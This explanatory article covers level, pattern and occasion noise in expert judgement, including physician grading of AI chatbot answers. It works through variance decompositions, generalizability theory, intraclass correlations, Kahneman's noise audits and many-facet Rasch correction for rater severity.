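# Level noise and pattern noise in expert judgement, and in the grading of AI outputs

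## What level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise are

In the study of judgement, noise is unwanted variation among judgements of the same case. Two physicians may give one patient different diagnoses, and two courts may pass very different sentences for the same crime. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein made the term widely known with their 2021 book *Noise*, which separates several kinds. Level noise arises because some raters (anyone who gives a judgement) are harsher or more lenient on average than others. Pattern noise arises because raters react differently to particular cases. Occasion noise, usually counted within pattern noise, is the variation in one person's judgements of the same case at different times. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* points out that medicine has studied the same problem under the names inter-rater and intra-rater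 reliability. Educational testing has had the mathematics for it since the 1960s.

The distinction now also matters for AI. Many chatbot answers have no answer key, so developers ask physicians and other experts to grade them, and the experts disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of the cases in HealthBench, a large collection of graded medical answers from AI systems. To act on such a figure, a test designer needs to know whether the disagreement comes from a few harsh graders or from graders reading particular answers differently.

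### The error equation

Suppose that a case has a correct answer. The error of a judgement is its distance from that answer, above or below. Bias is the average of the errors, and noise is their variability, which statisticians measure as a standard deviation. Kahneman gave the relation between them in an interview, Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

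If three raters score a chatbot's response 5, 2 and 2 when the correct score is 4, their errors are +1, −2 and −2. The average error is −1, so the squared bias is 1. The raters' average score is 3, and their scores differ from it by +2, −1 and −1. The squares of these differences average 2, which is the squared noise. The squared errors are 1, 4 and 4, and they average 3, the sum of the squared bias and the squared noise. Reducing squared noise by one unit therefore improves accuracy exactly as much as reducing squared bias by one unit.

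If the correct score were 3 instead of 4, bias would disappear and the mean squared error would drop to 2, but noise squared would still be 2, because it depends only on how far the raters' scores are from one another. An organisation can therefore measure noise without knowing the right answer. In what Kahneman and his co-authors call a noise audit, people who do interchangeable work judge the same realistic cases independently, and the auditor looks at the spread of their judgements. Nesterak recalls from the book that executives at one insurance company expected their underwriters to differ by about 10 percent, but the audit found a difference of about 55 percent.

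An audit of this kind cannot detect bias. If a fluent but wrong answer fools every rater equally, they all agree and the measured noise is zero. The definition also counts only unwanted variation as noise. Kahneman had in mind organisations that want consistent judgements, and he did not want film reviewers to agree.

### A worked example

Three raters, A, B and C, each score the same four responses from 0 to 10.

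| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Rater's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Rater B | 2 | 7 | 4 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Rater C | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Case mean | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5.5 |

The differences among the case means (3, 5, 6 and 8) are differences in quality as the panel sees it, not noise. System noise is the spread of scores within each column. For Response 1, the scores deviate from their mean by +2, −1 and −1, so the average squared deviation is 2.00. The same calculation gives 2.67 for Responses 2 and 3, and 0.67 for Response 4. The average of these four values is 2.00, which is system noise squared.

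Level noise is the standard deviation of the raters' means. A's mean is one point above the overall mean of 5.5, B's is equal to it, and C's is one point below. The squared differences are 1, 0 and 1, and their average, 0.67, is level noise squared.

For pattern noise, work out what each score would have been if raters differed in severity alone, and compare it with the actual score. Response 3 has a mean of 6, and B is neither harsh nor lenient on average, so severity predicts a 6 from B. B gave a 4, a deviation of −2. On Response 2, A's score of 5 equals the panel's average exactly and looks like perfect agreement. But A usually scores a point above the panel, so severity predicts a 6, and A was a point harder on this response than A's own habit would suggest. Here are all twelve deviations:

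| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Rater B | −1 | +2 | −2 | +1 |
| Rater C | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Their squares add up to 16, and 16 divided by 12 is 1.33, which is pattern noise squared. The parts add up to the whole:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise², or 2.00 = 0.67 + 1.33

Only the squares of the noises add, not the noises, which are standard deviations of 1.41, 0.82 and 1.15 points. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article for radiation oncologists, gives the same equation with a clinical example. An oncologist who always outlines a larger area for treatment than a colleague contributes level noise, and oncologists who respond inconsistently to a particular subtype of tumour contribute pattern noise.

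Correcting for severity removes level noise but leaves pattern noise. If we take one point off all of A's scores and add one to all of C's, every rater averages 5.5. The scores from A, B and C are then 4, 7 and 4 for Response 2, and 7, 4 and 7 for Response 3. B, whose average needed no correction, still scores Response 2 three points higher than both colleagues do, and Response 3 three points lower.

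Severity is measured relative to the panel's average, so C may be right despite being harsher than A and B. If all three are too generous, the excess they share is bias.

### Why the plain formula overstates level noise

A's mean of 6.5 is based on four responses, which are too few for A's particular likes and dislikes to cancel out. Four other responses would have given a slightly different mean. Every rater's mean therefore contains some pattern noise, which makes the raters look further apart in severity than they are.

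Analysis of variance supplies a correction, which works with two "mean squares":

- The mean square for raters is the number of cases times the sum of the squared rater deviations, divided by the number of raters less one: 4 × (1 + 0 + 1) / 2 = 4.00.
- The mean square for interaction is the sum of the squared deviations in the second table, divided by (raters − 1) × (cases − 1): 16 / 6 = 2.67.

If raters and cases are random samples from larger pools, the mean square for interaction estimates pattern noise squared. The mean square for raters estimates pattern noise squared plus four times level noise squared, four being the number of cases. Subtracting and dividing isolates level noise:

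level noise² = (mean square for raters − mean square for interaction) / number of cases = (4.00 − 2.67) / 4 = 0.33

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the formula for AI models that answer test items. Here, raters replace the models and cases replace the items. The corrected estimates for the table are 0.33 for level noise squared and 2.67 for pattern noise squared, which add up to 3.00. This total is higher than the earlier 2.00 because the corrected formula estimates the noise in the wider pool of raters, while the plain one describes only these three people. The proportions change more than the total does, with level noise falling from a third of system noise under the plain formula to a ninth under the corrected one.

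The overstatement shrinks as the number of cases grows. With four cases, the variance of the raters' means includes a quarter of the pattern noise (0.67 of the 2.67), but with a hundred it includes only a hundredth, so the plain and corrected figures are nearly the same. The correction is important when an audit asks each expert to judge only five or six cases.

The subtraction sometimes gives a negative number, even though a variance can't be negative. In *Generalizability Theory*, a supplement to a Council of Europe manual on language examinations, Verhelst (2004) reports a rater component of −0.02 percent of total variance among Australian markers of a reading test in the international PISA study. He takes such values as a sign that the true figure is near zero, and analysts customarily treat them as zero. Estimates from only three raters and four cases are also very unstable, so the ones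 above serve only to show the arithmetic.

### Stable pattern noise and occasion noise

B gave Response 3 a 4 where severity predicted a 6. B may care about something that this response lacks, such as a warning to see a doctor, and would give it a 4 again next month. Or B may have read it hastily before lunch. The low score is stable pattern noise if it would recur and occasion noise if it would not:

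pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, a study of grant applications in Norway, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) illustrate recurring pattern noise with one reviewer who is consistently harder than colleagues on quantitative proposals and another who is consistently harder on qualitative ones. Their disagreement is no longer random to someone who knows these habits. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) describes apparent noise more generally as structured variation once an analyst has modelled raters' severity and the attributes they value. Sibony gave McKinsey Quarterly an example of occasion noise, in which people meet the same problem twice, fail to recognise it and answer differently.

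No statistical method can separate pattern noise from occasion noise in a single round of scores, because each rater has scored each response only once. The deviation in that score is the sum of a lasting reaction and a passing one. To separate them, the investigator has to ask the same raters to judge the same cases again, after enough time or other work that they do not simply remember their first answers.

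Suppose that A, B and C score the four responses a second time, in the same general mood as before, and that the squared difference between a judge's first and second scores for a response averages 2. Each difference includes the occasion noise of two judgements, so half the average, 1.00, estimates occasion noise squared. The remaining 1.67 of the 2.67 for pattern noise is then stable.

Many graders of AI outputs mark a written criterion only as met or not met. If a physician would mark a criterion as met on half of all occasions, the variance of a single mark is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the physician would mark it as met nine times in ten, the variance is 0.09. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the same effect for right and wrong answers, and notes that with one mark per cell this random part cannot be separated from the interaction. In its simulations, the estimate of the interaction was badly inflated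 until the trials were repeated.

A mood that lasts a whole session lowers or raises all the scores a rater gives that day. It is occasion noise because it will pass, but in a single session it shifts the rater's mean and so is counted as level noise. If C was tired and took a point off every score, a rested C would have averaged 5.5, like B. Level noise squared, by the plain formula, would then have been 0.22 instead of 0.67, with pattern noise unchanged.

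Shavelson (1991), in *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements*, illustrates the effect with an invented example. Five soldiers load, unjam and unload a revolver on two occasions while four observers time them. Lasting differences among the observers' averages have a variance of 2.45. Differences in how observers time particular soldiers have a variance of 8.75. Shifts in an observer's general level from one occasion to the other, the counterpart of a session's mood, have a variance of 3.20. If the study had covered only one occasion, the 2.45 and the 3.20 would have merged, and the observers' severity would have seemed more than twice as variable as it was.

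### What each design can separate

How much an investigator can learn about these kinds of noise depends on which raters judge which cases. In a crossed design, every rater judges every case, while in a nested design, each case or person being assessed has its own raters.

| Design | What it can separate | What stays mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Many raters, one case | System noise on that case | Level noise and pattern noise |
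| One rater per case | Level noise, if chance decides who gets which case and each rater has many | Pattern noise and real differences between cases |
| Crossed, one judgement each | Level noise and pattern noise | Stable pattern noise and occasion noise; lasting severity and the session's mood |
| Crossed, repeated on other days | Lasting severity, stable pattern noise and occasion noise | Little, if raters have forgotten their first answers |

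One case is too few to show whether a rater is harsh in general. In the worked example, B and C both give Response 1 a 2 and look equally harsh, but the other three columns show that C is harsh in general and B is not. Where each case has a single rater, as in most courts and clinics, nobody sees what a colleague would have decided. An analyst can still compare raters' averages, but only if cases are assigned at random; otherwise a rater may look strict because they had weaker cases. A 1981 study of sentencing by American judges used the rarer crossed design, in which every rater judges the same cases.

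Many real data sets lie between these designs. Kreiter, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments*, analysed ratings of 299 medical students in emergency departments. Three clinical teachers rated each student, each of them on two occasions, and the analysis treated the teachers as nested within students. Differences between raters accounted for 59 percent of the variance, and differences between students for 23 percent. But the 59 percent combines the teachers' severity with their reactions to particular students, and the design could not separate the two. Kreiter and colleagues regret this, because the two have different meanings. Teachers who differ in severity expect different standards of the same performance, which is easy to interpret. Teachers who rank the students differently may be assessing different things, which casts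 doubt on what the scores measure. The repeat ratings also covered new shifts with new patients, so the remaining 18 percent is only a rough measure of occasion noise.

All of these designs require raters to work independently. Verhelst warns that if raters confer, the results are misleading and useless, because conferring removes the disagreement before it can be measured.

### The same quantities in generalizability theory

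The statistics behind the split are older than this use of the word "noise". Classical test theory divided a score into a true part and a single error term. Generalizability theory divides that error by source. Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser, Harinder Nanda and Nageswari Rajaratnam set out the theory in full in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), though its essentials date from technical reports of 1960 and 1961, according to Brennan's *Coefficients and Indices in G Theory*.

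In the theory, the object of measurement is the thing being assessed, and a facet is a set of conditions that could have been different, such as the raters, the test questions or the days. A "G study" estimates a variance component for each source of variation. A "D study" uses these estimates to work out how many raters or questions a future assessment needs. The terms correspond as follows.

| Noise vocabulary | Generalizability theory |
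|---|---|
| Level noise squared | Variance component for raters |
| Stable pattern noise squared | Rater-by-case interaction |
| Shift in a rater's mood for a whole session | Rater-by-occasion interaction |
| Occasion noise on a single case | Rater-by-case-by-occasion interaction, with remaining error |
| Pattern noise squared, one judgement per cell | Residual: interaction and error together |

The contents of the residual depend on which sources of variation the model includes. *Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) gives a teaching example in which raters mark several essays by each student in a group. The component for raters, which reflects differences in their stringency, is 0.02. The component for students and raters together, which reflects how differently raters rank the students, is 0.04. The residual is 0.12, larger than both combined. It includes particular raters' reactions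 to particular students' answers on particular essay topics, along with every source of error the model leaves out. If an analyst dropped essay topics from the model, the topics' effects would move into the remaining terms, and the residual would grow even though the raters' behavior had not changed.

The newer terms have less settled definitions. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) define level noise as above, as the standard deviation of the raters' means, but they define pattern noise as the standard deviation of the case means. In the worked example that would be 1.80, and it would still be 1.80 if all three raters agreed on every score. Kejriwal and colleagues noticed this problem and added a modified measure, based on how much the disagreement varies from case to case. It is zero when raters agree perfectly,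 but also when they disagree by the same amount on every case, so neither measure is the rater-by-case interaction.

### Two uses of the intraclass correlation

Studies of raters often report an intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the total variance in ratings that comes from one source. That source is usually the cases being rated, so a higher ICC means more agreement among raters. Hesselberg and colleagues explain that in grant review, an ICC of 0.75 means that 75 percent of the variance comes from the applications and 25 percent from everything else. In other studies the source is the raters, so the ICC is the share due to level noise and a lower value is better.

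In the worked example, the mean square for cases is 13.00, so the variance component for cases is (13.00 − 2.67) / 3 = 3.44. Adding 0.33 for raters and 2.67 for interaction gives a total of 6.44. The ICC for cases is 3.44 / 6.44, or 0.53, and the ICC for raters is 0.33 / 6.44, or 0.05. Someone who mistook the 0.05 for a measure of agreement would greatly underestimate how much the panel agrees. Someone who took it for the total disagreement would overestimate the panel's agreement, because interaction accounts for another 0.41 of the variance, which neither ICC shows separately.

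Borgohain and Mariathas use ICC in both senses. They cite an earlier evaluation of medical AI in which the ICC between clinicians was 0.43, a measure of agreement about the cases. Their own "physician ICC" for HealthBench, 2.4 percent, is the share of variance due to differences among physicians, and they rightly interpret it as level noise.

An ICC for cases also depends on which cases are chosen. If the four responses had been closer in quality, with a variance component of 1.00 instead of 3.44, the ICC would have dropped from 0.53 to 0.25 with the same noise. The ICC also depends on whether it describes one rater or the average of several. The mean of A, B and C has an ICC of about 0.78.

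Hesselberg and colleagues attribute 3.1 percent of disagreement to stable tendencies of reviewers, but this figure does not measure level noise. Their model explains the size of the gap between a reviewer's score and the average for the application, whatever its direction. A reviewer who always scores a point too high and one who always scores a point too low have gaps of the same size, so the difference in severity between them adds nothing to the 3.1 percent.

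## The view that raters differ mainly in how they react to particular cases

Kahneman's interest in noise began with a noise audit at an insurance company. He and Sibony had its underwriters, who decide what a customer should pay for cover, set premiums for the same fictitious customers. They then compared the underwriters in pairs, dividing the gap between two premiums by their average. Executives expected a difference of 10 percent, which is the gap between premiums of $950 and $1,050. The audit found a median difference of 55 percent, equivalent to premiums of $725 and $1,275. The company's claims adjusters differed by 43 percent, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. The economist Arnold Kling's review of *Noise* for Econlib quotes a median guess of 10 percent from 828 chief executives and senior managers in a variety of industries.

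Such errors do not cancel out across many customers, because an insurer loses business when it charges too much and loses money when it charges too little. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* makes the same point about referrals for coronary angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries. The overall referral rate can look right while some patients have a needless procedure and others miss one they need.

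In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) argue that disagreement of this kind is common wherever professionals use judgement, and that most of it is pattern noise. The underwriters' 55 percent measures system noise, so it does not support the second claim by itself. An underwriter who asks for $1,275 may simply charge everyone more, which would be level noise. To separate the two, the book relies on crossed studies, such as the 1981 study of American judges, and on a psychological account of why people would react differently to particular cases.

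### Where pattern noise comes from

The simplest cause is that people weigh the same features differently. Suppose two underwriters rate a customer's risk from 0 to 10 by combining a score for past claims with a score for the state of the building. The first gives past claims 80 percent of the weight, and the second gives them 20 percent.

| | Past claims | Building | First underwriter | Second underwriter |
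|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer X | 9 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Customer Y | 4 | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| Customer Z | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Both underwriters average 6.3, so there is no level noise, but they differ by three points on X and on Y. They agree on Z only because the two features affect its score in the same direction.

Hard cases present "multiple, conflicting cues", a phrase that getAbstract's *You've Got a "Noise" Problem and You Don't Even Know It* quotes from the book, and raters resolve these conflicts differently. Kahneman told Nesterak that intuition produces a simple, coherent story by leaving out whatever contradicts it. One underwriter may see X as a careless owner whose building happens to be sound, and another as a careful owner who has had bad luck. Both will feel confident, because neither story contains anything that contradicts it. Psychological biases can create noise in the same way.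 *Precision in the Face of Noise* explains that a bias everyone shares adds to statistical bias, while one that takes a different form in each person adds to noise.

Raters also bring associations from their own past. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* describes a doctor who once missed an important diagnosis in a farmer and now refers every farmer with chest pain for angiography. This doctor may refer no more patients overall than colleagues do.

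People seem unable to describe their own habits of judgement accurately, though they can apparently recognise them. Some of the evidence comes from social judgment theory, a line of psychological research that began in 1955. Its main technique is to have people judge many cases and then, for each person, fit an equation that shows how much weight they gave each feature. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory*, describe a study in which university teachers assigned salaries to profiles of academics. Forty of them also stated what weight they gave each item. For all forty, the fitted weights predicted further salary decisions better than the stated weights did. In another study, 11 accounting students who had rated job offers tried to find their own fitted weights in a table covering 40 students, and seven succeeded.

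Doherty and colleagues call such a set of weights a "judgment policy" and equate it with the book's stable pattern noise, though they prefer to treat differences in policy as possible grounds for honest disagreement. But stable pattern noise comes only from the differences between raters' policies. If both underwriters gave past claims 80 percent of the weight, each would have a policy but there would be no pattern noise between them.

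### Why severity is easier to see

Differences in severity show up in ordinary records. A court can count how often each judge grants asylum, and colleagues usually know who is strict. Pattern noise is harder to see because it largely cancels out in a rater's average, as it did for the two underwriters. A manager who compares averages will miss it, and when each case has only one rater, averages are all there is to compare.

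Noise in general is also harder to notice than bias. If a company rejects a qualified candidate because she is a woman, people can recognise the bias in that one decision and name its cause. Kahneman told The Conversation that people can identify noise only in a set of judgements, not in a particular one.

Meetings also hide disagreement. Sibony gave McKinsey Quarterly the example of colleagues forecasting inflation. If they write down their forecasts separately, the figures will be very different, but if the boss speaks first, the others will move towards the boss's figure. Even people who have known each other for years may not know how the other weighs a case. Doherty and colleagues describe an experiment in which managers and union officials at Dow Chemical re-enacted their negotiations over a bitter strike in 1971. After years of dealing with each other, they were confident that they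 knew how their counterparts weighed the four issues in dispute, but their judgements of 25 possible contracts showed that they were wrong.

### The ordering and its hedges

According to Kahneman and colleagues, noise is usually larger than bias, and pattern noise is usually larger than level noise. They divide pattern noise into stable pattern noise and occasion noise, and say the stable part is usually larger than either occasion noise or level noise. Kling quotes their summary: "Noise is mostly a product not of level differences but of interactions".

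They call this ordering tentative and say that it has clear exceptions. They think the noise in asylum cases is almost certainly mostly level noise. Peter (2021), in *Noise*, a review on the Bayesian Investor Blog, repeats the book's figures, in which an applicant's chances range from 5 to 88 percent depending on the judge. If the strictest and most lenient of these judges decided the same 100 applications at their usual rates, the strict judge would grant 5 and the lenient judge 88. The strict judge could grant at most 5 that the lenient judge refused, while the lenient judge would grant at least 83 that the strict judge refused. Nearly all of their disagreement would run in one direction, as it does when raters differ in severity.

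The hedges are easily lost, as in slides on the website of the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, which reduce the ordering to "Pattern noise is the biggest". Kahneman was more careful, telling McKinsey Quarterly that the book was "still green, not ripe", because at 87 he could not work on the idea for the usual 15 years first.

The claim that noise exceeds bias is hard to test because judgements such as prison sentences have no known correct answer. Kahneman told Nesterak only that he suspected noise was the larger problem in many situations.

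The older research does not clearly support the book's claim that stable pattern noise exceeds occasion noise. Doherty and colleagues report a study in which 16 insurance managers assessed job applicants from their files. When tested on files held back for the purpose, the equation fitted to each manager's judgements correlated with those judgements at between 0.45 and 0.70, so it explained between 20 and 49 percent of their variance. Doherty and colleagues treat the unexplained part as an estimate of occasion noise, which would make occasion noise very large. But the unexplained part also includes stable reactions that the equation misses, just as an equation would miss the doctor's rule about farmers if nobody had recorded the patients' occupations. Occasion noise is probably lower than their estimate, but this kind of study cannot show by how much.

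### The noise audit

A full noise audit, as the book describes it, has four steps:

1. The auditor secures the support of managers, chooses the raters and prepares the cases.
2. Executives say how much disagreement they expect, and the raters say how confident they are in their judgements.
3. Each rater judges the cases alone and anonymously, answering a precise question, such as what premium to charge.
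4. The auditor calculates how far the answers differ and compares the result with what the executives expected.

The executives' guesses are meant to make the result hard to dismiss, and are not used to calculate noise. This matters because organisations tend to be surprised by an audit and then do nothing, as Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly. He said that many already have information that they have a noise problem and prefer not to look at it.

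Sibony described an audit at an investment firm where analysts valued the same company from the same accounts and differed by 44 percent on average. With only one case, the firm could not tell level noise from pattern noise, so it could not choose a remedy. A common standard of valuation would help with level noise, where some analysts are always optimistic or always pessimistic, but analysts who disagree about one company in particular, which is pattern noise, need to discuss what they look at.

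### Decision hygiene

Kahneman and colleagues call their remedies decision hygiene. Like washing hands, these procedures prevent errors that nobody ever identifies.

The most widely applicable remedy is to average independent judgements. This reduces every kind of noise, because one rater's severity, habits and mood are unrelated to another's. The average of n raters' judgements has one nth of the squared noise of a single rater's, so averaging four raters' judgements halves the noise. In the earlier worked example, the corrected estimate of system noise squared was 3.00 for one rater and would be 1.00 for the average of three. Averaging does not change bias. Averaging several judgements by the same person would reduce only occasion noise.

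Raters lose much of this benefit if they hear one another's judgements before giving their own. *Precision in the Face of Noise* therefore suggests that members of tumour boards, where specialists discuss cancer patients, write down their recommendations before the discussion starts. The study of insurance managers gives some idea of the size of this benefit. A fitted equation had a correlation of 0.74 with the managers' average judgement, higher than for any manager alone. This shows that the average was more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate.

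A second remedy is to judge separate dimensions before reaching an overall verdict. Kahneman's model is the structured job interview, in which the interviewer scores each trait on the facts, independently of the others, and uses intuition only at the end. This should reduce pattern noise, because all raters consider the same features and have less chance to build a story around the first one they notice. It may also reduce occasion noise, if a passing mood affects judgement mainly through first impressions. It should do little to reduce level noise, since a harsh rater can be harsh on every dimension.

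It also doesn't make raters agree on weights. Even if the two underwriters agreed that customer X scores 9 for past claims and 4 for the building, they would still arrive at 8 and 5. The US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which fines trucking companies for safety violations, dealt with this problem after noticing that identical violations led to different fines depending on the investigator and the region. According to Doherty and colleagues, it brought investigators together in March 2005 and had them set fines independently for the same cases. Facilitators fitted an equation to each investigator's fines and showed the group how their weights differed. After several rounds of discussion and field testing, the investigators settled on a common formula, which the agency distributed on laptops.

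The third remedy is to compare cases with one another instead of scoring each on an absolute scale. Two managers may have different ideas of "outstanding" and still agree on which of two employees is better, so comparison removes level noise. It also removes differences in how widely raters spread their scores, which count as pattern noise in the split. A rater who uses the whole scale and one who stays near the middle may rank every case identically. Comparison does not remove disagreement when raters rank the cases differently. In the earlier worked example, A and C prefer Response 3 to Response 2, while B prefers Response 2.

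Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that relative scales can eliminate "a very big chunk of the noise". This is slightly at odds with the book's account of pattern noise. If changing the scale removes most of the noise, then most of it came from how raters use numbers, and less from how they react to particular cases.

### How reviewers received the book

A reviewer in the Los Angeles Review of Books was convinced that pattern noise is usually much larger than level noise, according to an extract on Book Marks. A more common complaint was that the idea was old. Sunstein had told an interviewer that "we think we’ve discovered a new continent". The statistician Andrew Gelman (2021), in *Thinking fast, slow, and not at all*, answered that the continent was already full of people, naming W. Edwards Deming, who promoted statistical quality control in industry, and the economist Fischer Black. Gelman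 was reacting to an interview and an extract, which he admitted did not summarise the book. But Kling also noted the lack of any connection with Deming's work, and Michael Blastland, in Prospect's *Signal failure*, observed that people might once have called the problem subjectivity. Doherty and colleagues pointed to nearly seven decades of their own field's research on inconsistency and disagreement.

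The best reply is that few organisations had measured their own noise. Kahneman told Nesterak that, in the underwriters' case, he was most impressed by how little people knew about the noise, and the guesses of the 828 executives suggest that this ignorance was widespread. Gelman conceded that statisticians may have failed to explain noise to policymakers and the public. One exception was the trucking regulator, which had carried out something very like a noise audit 16 years before the book appeared. Doherty and colleagues list similar projects at a medical centre and several state agencies.

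The idea could be right even if it was not new. Gelman raised a more serious objection a year later, in *Gaurav Sood’s review of the book Noise by Kahneman et al*. He agreed with Sood that the subject deserved a book, but also that the recommendations in *Noise* rest on a selective and uncritical reading of research that is often weak. His example was a study of whether calorie counts affect diners more when they are printed to the left of a dish's name. The objection matters more for judging each dimension separately than for averaging. Only experiments can show how much pattern noise separate judgements remove, whereas the gain from averaging follows from arithmetic as long as raters are independent.

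## The view that rater severity should be measured and removed

Examination boards have long had raters who mark the same essay differently. The boards usually train raters, have two of them mark each essay and report how often the two agree. Training makes raters more consistent with themselves, but differences in severity tend to remain. Many specialists in educational measurement therefore treat a rater as an instrument with a constant error, like a kitchen scale that always reads 20 grams too high. They estimate the error and subtract it. This removes what *Noise* calls level noise, which Kahneman and his co-authors think is usually smaller than pattern noise.

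The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a chapter by Thomas Eckes, uses a test of German as a foreign language to show why agreement between raters is a poor guide to rating quality. Eighteen trained raters marked essays by 307 people. Raters 13 and 16 gave the same final level to 60 percent of the essays they shared, one of the best results on the panel, while Raters 13 and 3 agreed on only 24 percent. But Raters 13 and 16 were the two most severe raters, and they agreed largely because both were harsh. Rater 3 was among the most lenient and never gave an essay a lower level than Rater 13 did. Disagreement that always runs in one direction is predictable, so a correction can remove it.

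### The many-facet Rasch model

In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model of test results in which the chance of a right answer depends on the person's ability minus the difficulty of the question. John Michael Linacre extended it in 1989 to other influences on a score, or "facets", such as raters. For a response that a rater scores on a written criterion, the many-facet model is:

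log (probability of score k / probability of score k − 1) = quality of the response − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for score k

The left side is the log-odds of one score over the next lower one, in units called logits. If a response is equally likely to get a 3 or a 4, the odds are 1 and the log-odds are 0. Each logit multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72. The threshold accounts for some steps on the scale being harder than others. For example, raters may move easily from 2 to 3 but hesitate to give a 5.

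The model uses log-odds because scores have a floor and a ceiling. A harsh rater can take a point off a middling essay but not off one that already has the lowest score. On the log-odds scale, a rater's severity has the same effect on every response.

The equation has no term for a rater's reaction to a particular response. The model allows raters to differ in severity and treats any other disagreement between them as chance. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, a help page for Linacre's software, describes such a rater as an "independent expert" rather than a "scoring machine".

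Severity can be estimated without knowing how good the responses are. Suppose two raters mark the same responses on criteria that are either met or not met, and they disagree on 93 marks. In 68 of these, only the lenient rater marked the criterion as met, and in the other 25, only the strict rater did. Under the model, each rater's odds of marking a criterion as met are e raised to the power (quality − difficulty − severity). Dividing the lenient rater's odds by the strict rater's cancels quality and difficulty, which leaves e raised to the difference in severity. The ratio of the two counts, 68 / 25 = 2.72, estimates the same quantity. This is about e, so the raters are about one logit apart.

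Rasch specialists use the term "invariance" to mean that the comparison between two raters does not depend on which responses they marked. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) describes invariance as one of the two commitments that set Rasch measurement apart from similar methods.

### Two responses that change places

Suppose the strict rater's severity is +0.5, the lenient rater's is −0.5, and the panel's average is zero. The strict rater marks Response P on ten criteria, and the lenient rater marks Response Q on the same ten. To keep the arithmetic simple, the difficulty of every criterion is zero, and so is the threshold.

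| | Response P | Response Q |
|---|---|---|
| Rater's severity | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Criteria met | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Odds of "met" | 6/4 = 1.50 | 7/3 = 2.33 |
| Log-odds | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Quality (log-odds plus severity) | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| Expected from an average rater | 7.1 of 10 | 5.9 of 10 |

Q has the higher raw score, but P is the better response after adjusting for rater severity. The last row shows the fair average, which is the score expected from a rater of average severity.

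The same thing happened to two people who took the German test, where marks ran from 2 to 5. One averaged 4.67 and the other 4.33, but the second had drawn the two most severe raters. Correcting for severity gave them fair averages of 4.60 and 4.84, and would have raised the second person's final level by one. The change of order is uncertain, because the two quality estimates, 4.14 and 5.38 logits, rest on six marks each, and the difference of 1.24 is about as large as its standard error. The correction adjusts for the severity of the raters each person drew, but not for other chance effects on the marks.

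Across all 307 people, fair and raw averages had a correlation of 0.96, but without the adjustment 53 people (17 percent) would have been placed one level higher or lower, 41 of them lower. The Council of Europe chapter counts these as misclassifications that the analysis prevented. That is true only if the average rater's standard is the right one, which the model cannot show.

### What the model needs

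Raters' severity can be compared only if a chain of shared cases links every rater to every other. If Raters A and B mark one batch of essays and Raters C and D mark another, low scores in the first batch could mean strict raters or weak essays, and no calculation can separate the two. The organisers of the German test prevented this by having one rater re-mark two essays from each of the other 17. Without those 34 essays, the panel would have split into three groups, and severity could not have been compared between them.

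The standard model also assumes that all raters are equally consistent, and that each rater's severity is the same for every person and from the start of the pile to the end. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, consider constant severity unrealistic in many settings. Raters get tired, and they may mark a decent essay down because the one before it was excellent.

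*A Differential Index Measuring Rater’s Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) notes that the model also assumes every rater, however severe, is more likely to pass the better of two students. Rater B in the opening worked example breaks this assumption by ranking Responses 2 and 3 in the opposite order to A and C, and no value for B's severity can explain that.

A rater's severity can also vary along the scale. A rater may be generous overall but reluctant to pass anyone. *When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings* found, in a simulation and in real data, that such differences affected who passed. Analysts can allow for this by estimating separate thresholds for each rater, but this requires many more marks per rater.

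### Testing for misfit

Once the software has estimated the model, it compares each mark with the score the model expects. It divides the difference by the standard deviation that the model predicts, squares the result and averages the squares over all of a rater's marks. This average, called a mean square, should be about 1. A common rule accepts values from 0.5 to 1.5, though stricter analysts set the upper limit at 1.3. A high value suggests an erratic or idiosyncratic rater. A low value means the marks vary suspiciously little, perhaps because the rater avoids the ends of the scale or copies a partner. Analysts usually report both "outfit", which is sensitive to a few very surprising marks, and "infit", which gives those marks less weight. In the German test, infit ranged from 0.75 to 1.39.

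When data fit the model poorly, Rasch specialists question the data, whereas most statisticians would change the model. Sachdeva and Boudol explain that these specialists treat a poor fit as information about the raters, the criteria or the quality they are trying to measure. This is a good way to find a rater who needs retraining.

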